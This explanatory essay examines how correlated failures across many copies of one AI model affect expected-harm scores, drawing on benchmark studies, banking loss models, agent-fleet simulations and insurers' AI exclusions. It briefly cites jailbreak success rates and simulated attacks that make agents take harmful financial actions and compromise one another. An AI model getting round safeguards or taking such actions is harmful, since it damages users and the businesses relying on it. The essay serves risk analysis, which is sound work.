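# Correlated failures across copies of one AI model and the summing of expected harms

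## What an expected-harm score adds up

An expected-harm score is an estimate of how much damage an AI model does on average over some period. An analyst computes it by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by its severity and adding the results over everything the model does. Companies run thousands or millions of copies of the same model at once. The copies have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), so a fault in one is usually a fault in all of them, and many can fail on the same day. Whether a sum of separate harms still measures the risk when this happens depends a good deal on what one takes the sum to mean.

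Engineers were working this way long before AI models existed. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An event tree starts from one small failure and follows the branches forward. Analysts put a probability on each small event and combine these into a probability for the accident. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think the approach carries over to AI only partly, because developers of a general-purpose AI model cannot list most of the ways it might fail, as a reactor's designers can.

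### The parts of the score

For an AI model, the probability in the score is the per-copy failure rate, which is the share of individual runs or deployments that fail, regardless of what the other copies do. Severity is the harm that one failure does, measured in a unit such as dollars or injuries. Exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could happen. It depends on how many copies are running and what people ask of them, so a dangerous model that nobody uses has no exposure and does no harm.

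The expected value of an uncertain quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For one throw of a die it is 3.5, a number the die cannot show. Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024) warn in their MIT notes, *Lecture 22*, that the expected value need not be a value you ever expect to see.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each for a different customer. A copy is one running deployment, with the same weights as the others but its own inputs and context. On any given day each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing harmfully, and each failure costs $1,000. One harmful failure by one copy is an incident. Write I₁ for a quantity that equals 1 if the first copy fails that day and 0 if it does not, I₂ for the second copy, and so on. The day's total harm is then

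L = $1,000 × (I₁ + I₂ + … + I₁₀₀₀₀).

The expected value of each I is the probability of failure, 0.001. So the company should expect 10 incidents a day on average, and the expected-harm score is $1,000 × 10,000 × 0.001 = $10,000 a day.

The expected-harm calculation has no term for how the copies' failures relate to one another. The usual measure of this is correlation, written ρ, which describes how much more often two copies fail together than they would by chance, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). If each copy fails with probability p on a given day, the chance that a given pair both fail that day is p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 0.001, the pair fails together one day in a million if ρ = 0 and one day in a thousand if ρ = 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the pair fail together about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often as chance would.

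Correlated failures usually have a shared cause, which is one condition that makes many copies fail, such as a faulty update or an unusual input that reaches them all. A joint failure occurs when many copies fail in the same period from a shared cause.

### Scores of this kind in use

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, the standard test sets that developers use to compare models. It proposes estimating expected harm by multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how common the relevant requests are in real use and how severe the consequences of a failure are.

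Yu and colleagues use copyright as their worked example. On one benchmark, 0.6% of copyright-related jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. About 1% of real conversations contain a known jailbreak pattern (a stand-in, since nobody has a good figure for copyright jailbreaks). Roughly 0.2% of infringement complaints end in a lawsuit. A platform with 1,000 daily users receives about 3.65 million queries a year, and a typical award of statutory damages is $31,591. Rounding each factor to a power of ten, Yu and colleagues arrive at about $10,000 a year. The factors imply less than one paid claim every two years, so $10,000 is an average that the platform would rarely pay in any single year.

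The $31,591 is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, chosen to represent a typical case, but an expected value requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull upward. If awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the spread that Yu and colleagues report would make the ordinary average about thirteen times larger, which would raise the score by the same factor. They describe the exercise as illustrative and accurate only to an order of magnitude.

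A second illustration from Yu and colleagues shows how much exposure matters. In test conversations about suicide attempts by US teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the researchers put its platform's share of use at 59%, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 5's platform.

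Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation for deliberate misuse. For each route of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They subtract what attackers would have done without AI, add up the routes, and scale the total by how freely the developer releases the model. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on open public access, their illustrative inputs give about $68 billion of additional cyber harm a year. The arithmetic is the same as in the running example, with attacks in place of copies. Anterola and colleagues count "independent attack attempts", but whether the attempts are independent matters less than this wording suggests.

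Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, propose a third score in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They adapt the formula banks use to estimate expected losses on loans, multiplying the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm and the "blast radius", meaning how many records, accounts or dollars the action can reach. They warn that these factors can rise together, because a single attack can make harmful actions more likely, harder to detect and wider in reach. Multiplying the average of each factor then underestimates the expected loss. In their worked example, the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages.

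In the running example, multiplying the average failure rate by the average cost understates expected harm if failures cost more on the days when they are more likely. Suppose that on nine days out of ten each copy fails with probability 0.0005 and a failure costs $500, while on the tenth day, when attackers are busy, the probability is 0.0055 and the cost is $5,500. Averaged over days, the failure rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the cost is still $1,000, so the score would be $10,000. The true average is $32,500 a day, because more than half of the incidents happen on the expensive day. Averaging severity over incidents instead of days corrects the error, since ten incidents a day at an average of $3,250 each make $32,500.

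This correlation is between factors within one product, so it changes the mean. Correlation between copies does not change the mean, because copies enter the score as terms in a sum.

### Why a sum appeals

An expected-harm score is attractive partly because it is convenient. A tester can run one copy a few thousand times, count the failures, and multiply, without running 10,000 copies side by side or working out how they affect each other.

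Putting a number on AI risks also lets people compare them with better-studied risks and set limits that a regulator can enforce, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), whose method Anterola and colleagues build on. The paper's example is aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The paper adds that anyone can check whether a number is wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and no rise appears, somebody has to revise the model, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to prove wrong. When *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* appeared in 2024, AI companies did not seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

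Comparing harms requires a common unit, though, and Nagaraj and Lee doubt that one exists. They see no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record into dollars or into a compliance breach, and they think setting one merely hides a value judgement in a constant. Anterola and colleagues partly concede the point by measuring cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties.

Some critics go further and reject probabilistic scoring for AI altogether, arguing that failures emerge from the interaction of people, institutions and software rather than from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues answer that the same is true of nuclear plants and airliners, whose engineers still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. That seems a fair defence of using the score to rank problems, but it gives less support for using the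 score as proof of safety. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could arise.

### Three claims inside "harms can be added"

People who say that harms can be added may mean that expected values add, that the harms themselves add in the world, or that tests of single runs can supply the numbers to add. Only the first claim is a theorem.

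The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, a property called linearity of expectation. One way to calculate the expected total loss for a day is to add up the losses from all the copies in each possible outcome, multiply each total by that outcome's probability, and add the results. Another is to calculate each copy's expected loss across all the outcomes and then add over the copies. Both methods add the same terms in a different order, so they give the same total whether or not the copies fail together.

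Two dice that always show the same face still add up to 7 on average. Abel and colleagues have a better example, in which n diners put their phones on a revolving table and spin it. Either everyone gets their own phone back, with probability 1/n, or nobody does, and the average number of phones returned to their owners is exactly 1. It is also 1 if the diners draw phones at random from a bag, where the links between one diner's luck and another's are much weaker. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Linearity of Expectation*, state the case closest to the running example: n coins that each land heads with probability p give pn heads on average, whether or not the coins are independent. (Infinitely many terms need an extra condition, but 10,000 copies do not.)

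So the 10,000 copies produce an average of 10 incidents a day, however correlated their failures are. For the same reason, Anterola and colleagues could remove the word "independent" from their definition without changing their expected harm. They acknowledge that they treat routes of attack as separate even when some are linked, as when stolen passwords lead to ransomware. This doesn't change the sum either, provided the probability for ransomware already includes attacks that begin with stolen passwords and nobody counts the same damage twice.

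Under the additivity assumption, the harm of many incidents equals the sum of the harms each would do alone. In the running example, this means the ten-thousandth failure of the day costs $1,000, just as the first did. But the first may have cost only $1,000 because a colleague or another copy could take over the work, which may not be possible after thousands of failures. Whether the assumption holds is an empirical question about hospitals, banks and power grids. Harm that grows when failures coincide is superadditive, and harm that shrinks is subadditive. Yu and colleagues make a related point about severity, warning that twice the failure rate on extremist prompts "may produce far more than twice the real-world harm".

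A betting game in the MIT notes shows that correlation can change the mean when payoffs depend on combinations of results. Three players each stake two candies and guess a coin toss, and those who guess right share the pot. With independent guesses, each player breaks even on average. If two players secretly agree to always guess opposite ways, the third still guesses right half the time but loses half a candy per round on average, because she can never be the only winner. Linearity still holds for the payoffs, but her success rate alone isn't enough to calculate her average payoff, which also depends on who else is right.

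Even where harms do add, the sum can hide whether they come from one large incident or many small ones, which matters to lawmakers. California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI models, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their $68 billion is an annual total, mostly from small crimes far below that threshold. A thousand frauds of $1 million each add as much to the score as one attack costing $1 billion, but only the attack would meet the law's definition.

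The remaining claim, about measurement, holds if testers run the model in the same conditions, and in the same proportions, as the copies will meet in use, including any rare condition that makes many of them fail. Current practice gives little assurance of this. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates and that 68% test isolated, single-turn exchanges. They want developers to call the results observed frequencies and keep "probability" for estimates that allow for uncertainty, changing conditions and dependence among failures.

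Risk models that use more evidence often have the same gap. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current ones "simply assume parameter independence", which is rarely justified because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Modellers assume independence partly because estimating correlations takes a lot of work. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations to estimate, and ten have forty-five.

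For copies of one model, a more basic obstacle is that testers can't tell how often copies fail together from the per-copy failure rate, even if they know that rate exactly. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is compatible with every value of ρ from 0 to 1. The expected harm is the same $10,000 a day whether a company has about ten incidents every day or has none for years until all 10,000 copies fail at once.

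## What correlation changes in the total harm and what it leaves alone

Linearity of expectation has a short proof. Write X and Y for the harm that two copies do on the same day. Let ω stand for one way the whole day could go, and P(ω) for its probability. The expected value of the combined harm is

E[X + Y] = Σ [X(ω) + Y(ω)] P(ω) = Σ X(ω) P(ω) + Σ Y(ω) P(ω) = E[X] + E[Y],

where each sum runs over all the ways the day could go. Nothing in the middle step requires the copies to be independent. Albert Meyer (2013), in his MIT slides *Linearity of Expectation*, proves the rule the same way and states it explicitly for dependent quantities. Adding further copies one at a time extends it to all 10,000. How they behave jointly "is irrelevant", in the words of the textbook chapter *Lesson 26 Linearity of Expectation*, though only to the average.

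### How correlation widens the spread

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance between a quantity and its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It is in the same units as the quantity and is roughly the size of a typical departure from the mean.

Let N be the number of copies, out of n, that fail on a given day. It is the sum of the quantities I₁ to Iₙ from the running example, and its mean is np. Squaring the distance between N and np produces n terms that involve a single copy, each with an average of p(1 − p). It also produces n(n − 1) terms that pair one copy with another. The average of a pair term is the chance that both copies fail, minus p². That chance is p² + ρp(1 − p), so each pair term contributes ρp(1 − p). Adding everything up,

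Var(N) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With 10,000 copies and p = 0.001, the part outside the brackets is 9.99. If the copies are independent, the brackets equal 1 and the standard deviation is about 3.16 incidents, or $3,160 a day. At ρ = 0.01, the brackets equal about 101 and the standard deviation rises to about $31,800. If all the copies fail together, it is about $316,000, with no loss on 999 days in 1,000 and a $10 million loss on the other day.

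A correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times larger, because 10,000 copies produce nearly 100 million pair terms. Even ρ = 0.0001 doubles the variance. At that level, two given copies both fail on about 1.1 days in a million, compared with 1.0 if they failed independently, and nobody watching those two copies would notice the difference.

The losses average out over time, but slowly. Suppose the copies always fail together and each day is independent of the last. The company then has no incidents in about 69% of years, one $10 million day in 25%, and two or more in 5%. Its expected-harm score is $3.65 million a year, an amount it will never pay in any single year. A government that bears the losses of hundreds of such companies, with unrelated faults, could still sensibly plan with that number, but a single company with $5 million in the bank has a 31% chance of running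 out of money in its first year.

Correlation also makes days without incidents more common. With independent copies, such a day occurs about once in 60 years. Someone who cared only about how many days had an incident would prefer copies that always fail together.

In principle, one copy could be more likely to work when another fails, which would make ρ negative and the total steadier. But with many copies, ρ can be only slightly negative. The total's variance can't be negative, so ρ can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.0001 for 10,000 copies.

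### Why more copies do not dilute the shared part

Pooling many small risks usually makes the average more predictable, which is how insurance works. To see how far this helps with copies of one model, divide N by n to get the share of copies that fail. Its variance is

Var(N/n) = p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero but ρ does not change. In the running example, the expected harm per copy is $1 a day. With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the average harm per copy is $3.18 for 10,000 copies and $3.16 for a million. If the copies were independent, it would fall from 32 cents to 3 cents. At ρ = 0.01, the average over 10,000 copies is about as steady as the average over 99 independent copies, and adding more copies could never make it steadier than the average over 100 independent ones.

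Correlated failures can be modeled as a failure rate that a shared cause changes from day to day. The rate might be 1 in 10,000 on an ordinary day and 1 in 50 on the day of a faulty update. Running more copies averages out the luck of individual copies, so the share that fails gets closer to that day's rate. But the rate on the day of the faulty update is still 1 in 50, whether there are a hundred copies or a million.

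### Equal correlation, unequal worst days

Correlation and the failure rate together determine the variance, but not how bad the worst days are. Take two companies, each with 10,000 copies, an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and ρ = 0.01. At one, the failure rate varies from day to day, following a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). At the other, the copies fail independently on almost every day, at a rate just under 1 in 1,000, but about once in 100,000 days a shared cause makes every copy fail. The table compares both companies with the two extremes. The average loss is $10,000 a day in every row.

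| Pattern of failures | ρ | Days with no incident | 99th-percentile daily loss | Average loss over the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies fail independently | 0 | 1 in 22,000 | $18,000 | $19,000 |
| Failure rate drifts from day to day | 0.01 | 63 in 100 | $160,000 | $230,000 |
| Independent, with a rare failure of every copy | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 | $18,000 | $29,000 |
| All copies always fail together | 1 | 999 in 1,000 | $0 | $1 million |

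The 99th-percentile loss, which banks call value-at-risk, is $0 for copies that always fail together, because they fail on fewer than one day in a hundred. A regulator who capped value-at-risk would therefore approve the fleet whose losses vary most. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of days, is above $0 because one in ten of those days costs $10 million, but it still barely reflects the rare failure of every copy. By both measures, a company that can lose $10 million in a day looks much safer than one whose failure rate drifts.

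*Credit risk assessment of fixed income portfolios*, by Pagnoncelli and Cifuentes, describes a loan portfolio by two numbers, its default probability and its default correlation. An expected-harm score uses only one number. The two middle rows of the table share both of the portfolio numbers, so those numbers can't distinguish them. Understanding the worst days also requires a model of the shared cause.

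### The same arithmetic in pooled loans

Lenders faced this problem long before AI companies did. In structured finance, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in slices. The junior slice absorbs the first losses, and the senior slice loses money only once the junior slice is worthless. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) starts with a pool of two bonds, each with a 90% chance of paying $1 and a 10% chance of paying nothing. The junior slice pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the senior slice pays nothing only if both do.

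If the defaults are uncorrelated, the junior slice fails 19% of the time and the senior slice 1%. If they are perfectly correlated, each slice fails 10% of the time. The pool's expected loss is 20 cents in both cases, but perfect correlation moves nine cents of it from the junior investor to the senior one, so the junior investor is better off when the defaults are correlated.

Coval and colleagues then simulate pools of 100 bonds. Each bond has a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, and investors recover half the value of any that do. The senior slice, which makes up 88% of the pool, takes losses only after the pool has lost 12% of its value. At a default correlation of 0.20, the senior slice is rated AAA, the top rating. Its rating drops into the A range at 0.40, into the BBB range at 0.60, and to BB, which is below investment grade, at 0.80. As the correlation rises, the junior slice's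 rating improves, while the expected payoff of the whole pool stays the same.

Correlation can change the expected value of a slice, even though it can't change the expected value of the pool, because a slice's payoff depends on how many bonds default together and can't be calculated by adding up values for individual bonds. Slicing a second time makes the effect larger. In the simulation, Coval and colleagues pool the middle slices of 40 pools and divide them again. Raising the correlation inside the original pools from 0.20 to 0.60 then cuts the expected payoff of the new middle slice, initially rated AAA, by 25%.

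Rating agencies had built their expertise on rating single companies, which they could do without taking a view on correlation. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 14% of the initially AAA-rated slices of investment products backed by pools of mortgages, credit card debt and car loans. Testers who examine one copy of a model at a time are in much the same position as the agencies were when they rated single companies.

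Investors also underestimated how often borrowers would default and how much forced sales would reduce what lenders could recover. The extra defaults and lower recoveries raised the pools' expected loss, so the crisis does not cleanly show the effect of correlation when the average loss stays fixed.

### A simulated fleet of AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee apply the same banking methods to AI agents, meaning models that take actions such as moving money or editing records. They chose all their parameter values to illustrate the structure and did not estimate any from a real deployment, so the dollar figures are useful only for comparing one case with another.

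The simulation covers 500,000 customer sessions, in each of which an agent takes 12 steps that could do harm. An attack begins in 3% of sessions. It raises the chance of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cuts the recoverable share of the damage from 85% to 25%, and multiplies the reach of each action by 2.5. A common factor links the attacks on different agents, with a correlation of 0.55. This is the correlation between hidden, normally distributed variables that trigger an attack when they fall below a threshold, as in standard models of loan default. The correlation between the attacks themselves (ρ) is only about 0.2. Two agents come under attack together about 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.09% if attacks were independent.

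The expected loss is $59 per agent, counting only losses that the company could recover from. Nagaraj and Lee also calculate how much the company should hold in reserve per agent to cover losses at the 99% level. For a single agent, the reserve is $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, it falls to $153 per agent, because a bad session for one agent is usually an ordinary session for the others. If the 256 agents share a model, it is $782 per agent, about five times the reserve for independent agents.

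In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the shared fleet needs a reserve of $782, about a third of what a single agent needs, so it still gets about 70% of the saving that independence would bring. Their conclusion that the shared fleet "earns essentially no diversification credit" is stronger than these figures support. Pooling would bring no saving only if the agents' losses moved in perfect step, and in the simulation they don't.

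They also prove that part of the risk remains however large the fleet becomes. In the theorem, each agent's harm has an individual part, with average μ, and a shared shock of size M that strikes every agent at once with probability q. As the fleet grows, the individual parts average out to μ, and the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent, taken over the worst share s of cases, approaches Mq/s + μ, provided q < s. The expected loss is only Mq + μ. With M = 1, q = 0.03, μ = 0.15 and s = 5%, the expected shortfall is 0.75 and the expected loss is 0.18. The shock occurs in three of every five of those worst cases, which contributes 0.60 to the shortfall, and the individual harm adds 0.15. In simulations, the expected shortfall had settled at 0.752 by 2,048 agents.

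The hard part in practice is estimating q, because a company may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none. Nagaraj and Lee accept that q is the most important number in the calculation and also the hardest to know.

Nagaraj and Lee's most telling result for expected-harm scores may be a null result. They set limits on the outcomes of a single session, including $2,500 for the 99th-percentile financial loss and 1 in 1,000 for the chance of an irreversible catastrophe. Starting from safeguards that met every limit, they found that raising the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80 breached none of the limits, while making harmful steps one and a half times as likely breached almost all of them. Correlation between agents doesn't change the range of outcomes for any one session, so checking single-session limits can't reveal it. They therefore want companies to set a second group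 of limits for the fleet as a whole.

### When the average is wrong too

In the same simulation, multiplying the averages of factors that rise together gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure is $1,775. This 2.1-fold error occurs even with a single agent. Both figures include irreversible losses, which the $59 leaves out. Attacks begin in only 3% of sessions, but those sessions make up 98% of the costliest 1%.

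Agents that influence each other can also raise the average harm. Suppose each agent's harm includes a fraction λ of the average harm that the other agents do, perhaps because it copies their decisions. An increase in one agent's harm then raises the others' harm, which in turn raises its own. Nagaraj and Lee show that the average harm is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be without this influence, or 2.5 times at λ = 0.6.

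Contagion, in which one compromised agent compromises others, has a similar effect. If each incident directly causes η further incidents on average, the expected total is 1/(1 − η) times the number that began on their own, so η = 0.5 doubles the expected total. At η = 1 or above, the expected number of incidents grows without limit in this model. In a separate simulation of 4,000 agents, where each compromised agent passes the problem to two others on average, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts at a single point to about 5% of the fleet.

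Linearity of expectation holds even when failures are correlated, so the expected total harm is the sum of each agent's average harm, provided those averages describe agents working in the fleet. A failure rate from testing one copy alone leaves out the incidents that other copies would have caused.

Influence between agents can make failures coincide even across different models. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, every agent runs a different model, but all of them defer to their peers more in a crisis, with λ rising from 0.10 to 0.60 in 3% of cases. The average harm is 0.173, and the average over the worst 5% of cases is 0.292. Splitting the fleet into 64 groups that face separate crises removes most of the gap between the two averages, but a market-wide panic can't be split this way.

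The example depends on agents deferring more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture because no experiment has tested it. The evidence they have on deference in ordinary conditions is fairly reassuring. They describe experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025), who gave language models a task that researchers had earlier given to financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans. Models explicitly told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, but they also followed it more often when it wasn't.

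## When many failures at once are worse than the same failures apart

In the running example every incident costs $1,000. Suppose instead that the company has repair crews who can handle 50 failures a day at $1,000 each. Once the crews are busy, the company has to hire contractors at short notice and compensate customers for the wait, so every further failure costs $5,000. A day with N incidents then costs

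h(N) = $1,000 × N, if N is 50 or less;

h(N) = $50,000 + $5,000 × (N − 50), if N is more than 50.

Independent copies have about ten incidents a day and almost never more than 50, so the expected cost is still $10,000 a day. If the copies always fail together, the company pays nothing on 999 days in 1,000. On the remaining day, the crews handle 50 failures for $50,000, and the other 9,950 cost $49.75 million. The average over all 1,000 days is $49,800 a day. A tester who saw one failure cost $1,000 and multiplied by the ten failures expected each day would estimate $10,000 a day for both fleets. For the fleet that fails together, that is about a fifth of the actual average.

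Both fleets still average ten incidents a day. The additivity assumption fails because the harm is superadditive, meaning that incidents do more harm when they coincide. Here, 40 incidents on each of two days cost $80,000 in total, while 80 on a single day cost $200,000.

Harm is convex if each further incident adds at least as much harm as the one before. Convexity is stricter than superadditivity. If a day without incidents causes no harm, convex harm is always superadditive, but superadditive harm need not be convex, because it can rise in steps. The theorem about the worst case requires convexity.

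### Why joint failure is the worst case

For copies with the same failure rate p, the proof takes a few lines. Draw the day's harm as a curve that runs from zero incidents to n, the whole fleet. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between its two ends, so

h(N) ≤ (N/n) × h(n).

The average of N is np, and averaging both sides gives

E[h(N)] ≤ p × h(n).

The right-hand side is the expected harm if the copies always fail together. No other pattern of failures with the same per-copy rate can cause more harm on average.

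*A Simple Geometric Proof That Comonotonic Risks Have the Convex-Largest Sum* (Kaas, Dhaene and colleagues, 2002) covers risks that differ in size and likelihood. Risks are comonotonic if none of them ever falls when another rises. For copies with unequal failure rates, a copy then fails only on days when every less reliable copy fails too. If each risk keeps its own distribution, the comonotonic arrangement gives the largest expected value for every convex function of the total, while the average total stays the same.

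The proof starts with the part of a loss that exceeds some limit d, as in an insurance policy that pays only above d. The limit can be divided into shares, one for each risk. The total's excess over d can't be larger than the sum of each risk's excess over its own share, because any risk that falls below its share offsets some of the others' excess. When the risks move together, one can choose the shares so that all the risks cross them at the same moment. No offsetting then occurs, and the two quantities are equal. The average of the summed individual excesses doesn't depend on how the risks relate, so no other arrangement can give the total a larger average excess. The result extends to any convex function, because such a function can be built from straight lines and excesses of this kind. The repair cost, for example, is $1,000 for every incident plus $4,000 for every incident beyond the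 50th.

Kaas and colleagues credit the result to a 1979 paper by Meilijson and Nadas on critical paths, the chains of tasks that determine how long a project takes. Actuaries adopted it because they often know each risk well but know little about how the risks are linked. Dhaene, Denuit and colleagues (2002), in *The concept of comonotonicity in actuarial science and finance*, look for approximations to sums in that situation. A tester who knows only a per-copy failure rate is in the same position. If the tester also knows h, the expected harm is at most p × h(n), or $49,800 a day. It is at least h(10) = $10,000, the harm on a day with exactly the average number of incidents, because the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average.

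Between these limits, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether failures at once are worse than the same failures apart. The table applies the repair costs to the four fleets from the earlier comparison of worst days.

| Pattern of failures | ρ | Average incidents a day beyond the 50th | Expected cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies fail independently | 0 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Independent, with a rare failure of every copy | 0.01 | 0.1 | $10,400 |
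| Failure rate drifts from day to day | 0.01 | 3.6 | $24,600 |
| All copies always fail together | 1 | 9.95 | $49,800 |

The two middle fleets have the same correlation, but the one with the worse single day does less than half as much harm on average. In that fleet, every copy fails at once on one day in 100,000, and those failures make up only about 1% of all incidents. In the other fleet, the failure rate drifts, and more than a third of all incidents come after the crews have run out.

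Correlation is enough to compare the fleets' expected extra harm in one special case, where that harm comes from pairs of incidents. Suppose that any two agents that fail on the same day send each other conflicting orders, which costs $10 a pair. Independent copies produce 50 such pairs a day on average, which cost $500. Copies with ρ = 0.01 produce about 550 pairs ($5,500), and copies that always fail together produce about 50,000 ($500,000). Both middle fleets have ρ = 0.01, so their expected extra cost is the same.

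### Where the extra harm comes from

Companies and public services hire enough staff for ordinary days, because idle crews are expensive. Emergency rooms, fraud teams and call centres therefore have a limit on how many cases they can handle promptly, like the 50 in the example. Past that limit people wait, and some problems get worse in the meantime. Failures can also obstruct the response. For example, robotaxis that stop in the same hour might block the streets that recovery trucks need.

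Joint failure can also remove the fallback. If one scheduling agent in a hospital fails, a clerk takes over its patients or the software sends the work to another copy. A tester measures the harm from that failure while everything else in the hospital works. If the backup is a copy of the same model and always fails with it, the backup is missing whenever the hospital needs it. Each incident then does more harm than the tester measured, starting with the first, well before any crew runs out of time.

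A cascade makes harm superadditive if the average number of further incidents that each incident causes (η) grows as more things fail. A supplier can wait for a late payment from one customer whose payment agent has broken down. If most of its customers miss payments at the same time, it may be unable to pay its own suppliers, who are short of money for the same reason. In Nagaraj and Lee's contagion model, η stays fixed, so the total grows by the same factor whether the original incidents happen together or a year apart. This raises the harm per original incident without making harm superadditive. In a fleet of limited size, harm can even be subadditive, because two outbreaks that happen together will reach some of the same copies.

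Buffers such as stock, cash and spare capacity have a similar effect, because they can absorb failures that are spread out but may run out when failures come together. A shop with three days of stock loses no sales if its ordering agent fails for a day in March, a day in June and a day in September. If the agent fails for five days in a row, the shelves are empty on the last two.

The 50 failures, the $5,000 and the resulting factor of five are invented. For any convex harm function, the sum can be too low by a factor of at most the average cost of an incident when every copy fails, divided by the cost of an incident on its own. In the example this is $4,980 divided by $1,000. If an analyst can show that a failure never costs more than twice as much in a crisis as on a quiet day, the sum is at least half the true figure. That limit can't be found by measuring failure rates more precisely,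 because it depends on hospitals, suppliers and repair crews.

### Insurers and linked claims

Insurers hold capital as a buffer against bad years, and some are already acting on the fear that AI claims could exhaust it. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, cites Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon. He said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not a fault at an AI provider that caused a thousand losses at once, which he called "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A thousand losses of $400 million would total $400 billion. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that he put the number of linked claims at 1,000 or 10,000.

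In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out six conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers can cover it. One is that losses are independent. A fault in a widely used model breaks this condition because every customer can have a claim at once. Leung and colleagues also think customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public materials rather than signed contracts, and found no product that covers losses of this kind across the market.

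AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked US regulators to approve policy wording that excludes AI claims. Tom's Hardware reports that Berkley's version would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of the product. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately but wanted the option. Chubb has reportedly agreed to cover some AI incidents, but not events that could cause "widespread" incidents at once. Leung and colleagues count an exclusion only if there is public evidence of the wording, so they list Berkley's as an exclusion but name Chubb only among the insurers that analysts expect to exclude generative AI.

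Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to adopt standard AI exclusions written by Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November. But John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

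Most of these exclusions are weak evidence about joint failure in particular. Berkley's wording would exclude a single chatbot's mistake as well as a thousand linked ones, and insurers have other reasons for caution. Mosaic, which sells specialist cover for software that uses AI, still declines to insure large language models because it considers them "a black box". The law firm Fenwick says insurers cite opacity and the difficulty of modelling losses, as well as large-scale harm. Chubb's reported exclusion is stronger evidence because it applies only to widespread events, not isolated ones. In a guide for its customers, Chubb warns that AI losses may become "more correlated and systemic" as companies rely more on outside vendors and errors repeat across transactions.

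Some of those who warn most strongly about such losses also sell insurance against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses. Wider costs could reach the trillions if insurers withdrew cover and businesses then used less AI. The study's co-authors include Kalinich and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario, not a forecast, and that some in the industry think the warnings are overstated, since AIUC gains if the market for AI cover grows. The co-authors acknowledge this criticism. Insurers that exclude AI claims give up premiums, so their caution is harder to attribute to a sales motive.

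A commercial interest doesn't make the scenario wrong, but there is little claims data to check it against. Leung and colleagues found no published loss history for any of the AI insurance products they studied. They acknowledge that if a serious failure at an AI provider hurt many customers and the insurance market carried on much as before, this would count against their view and mean that the correlation problem is smaller than insurers now assume.

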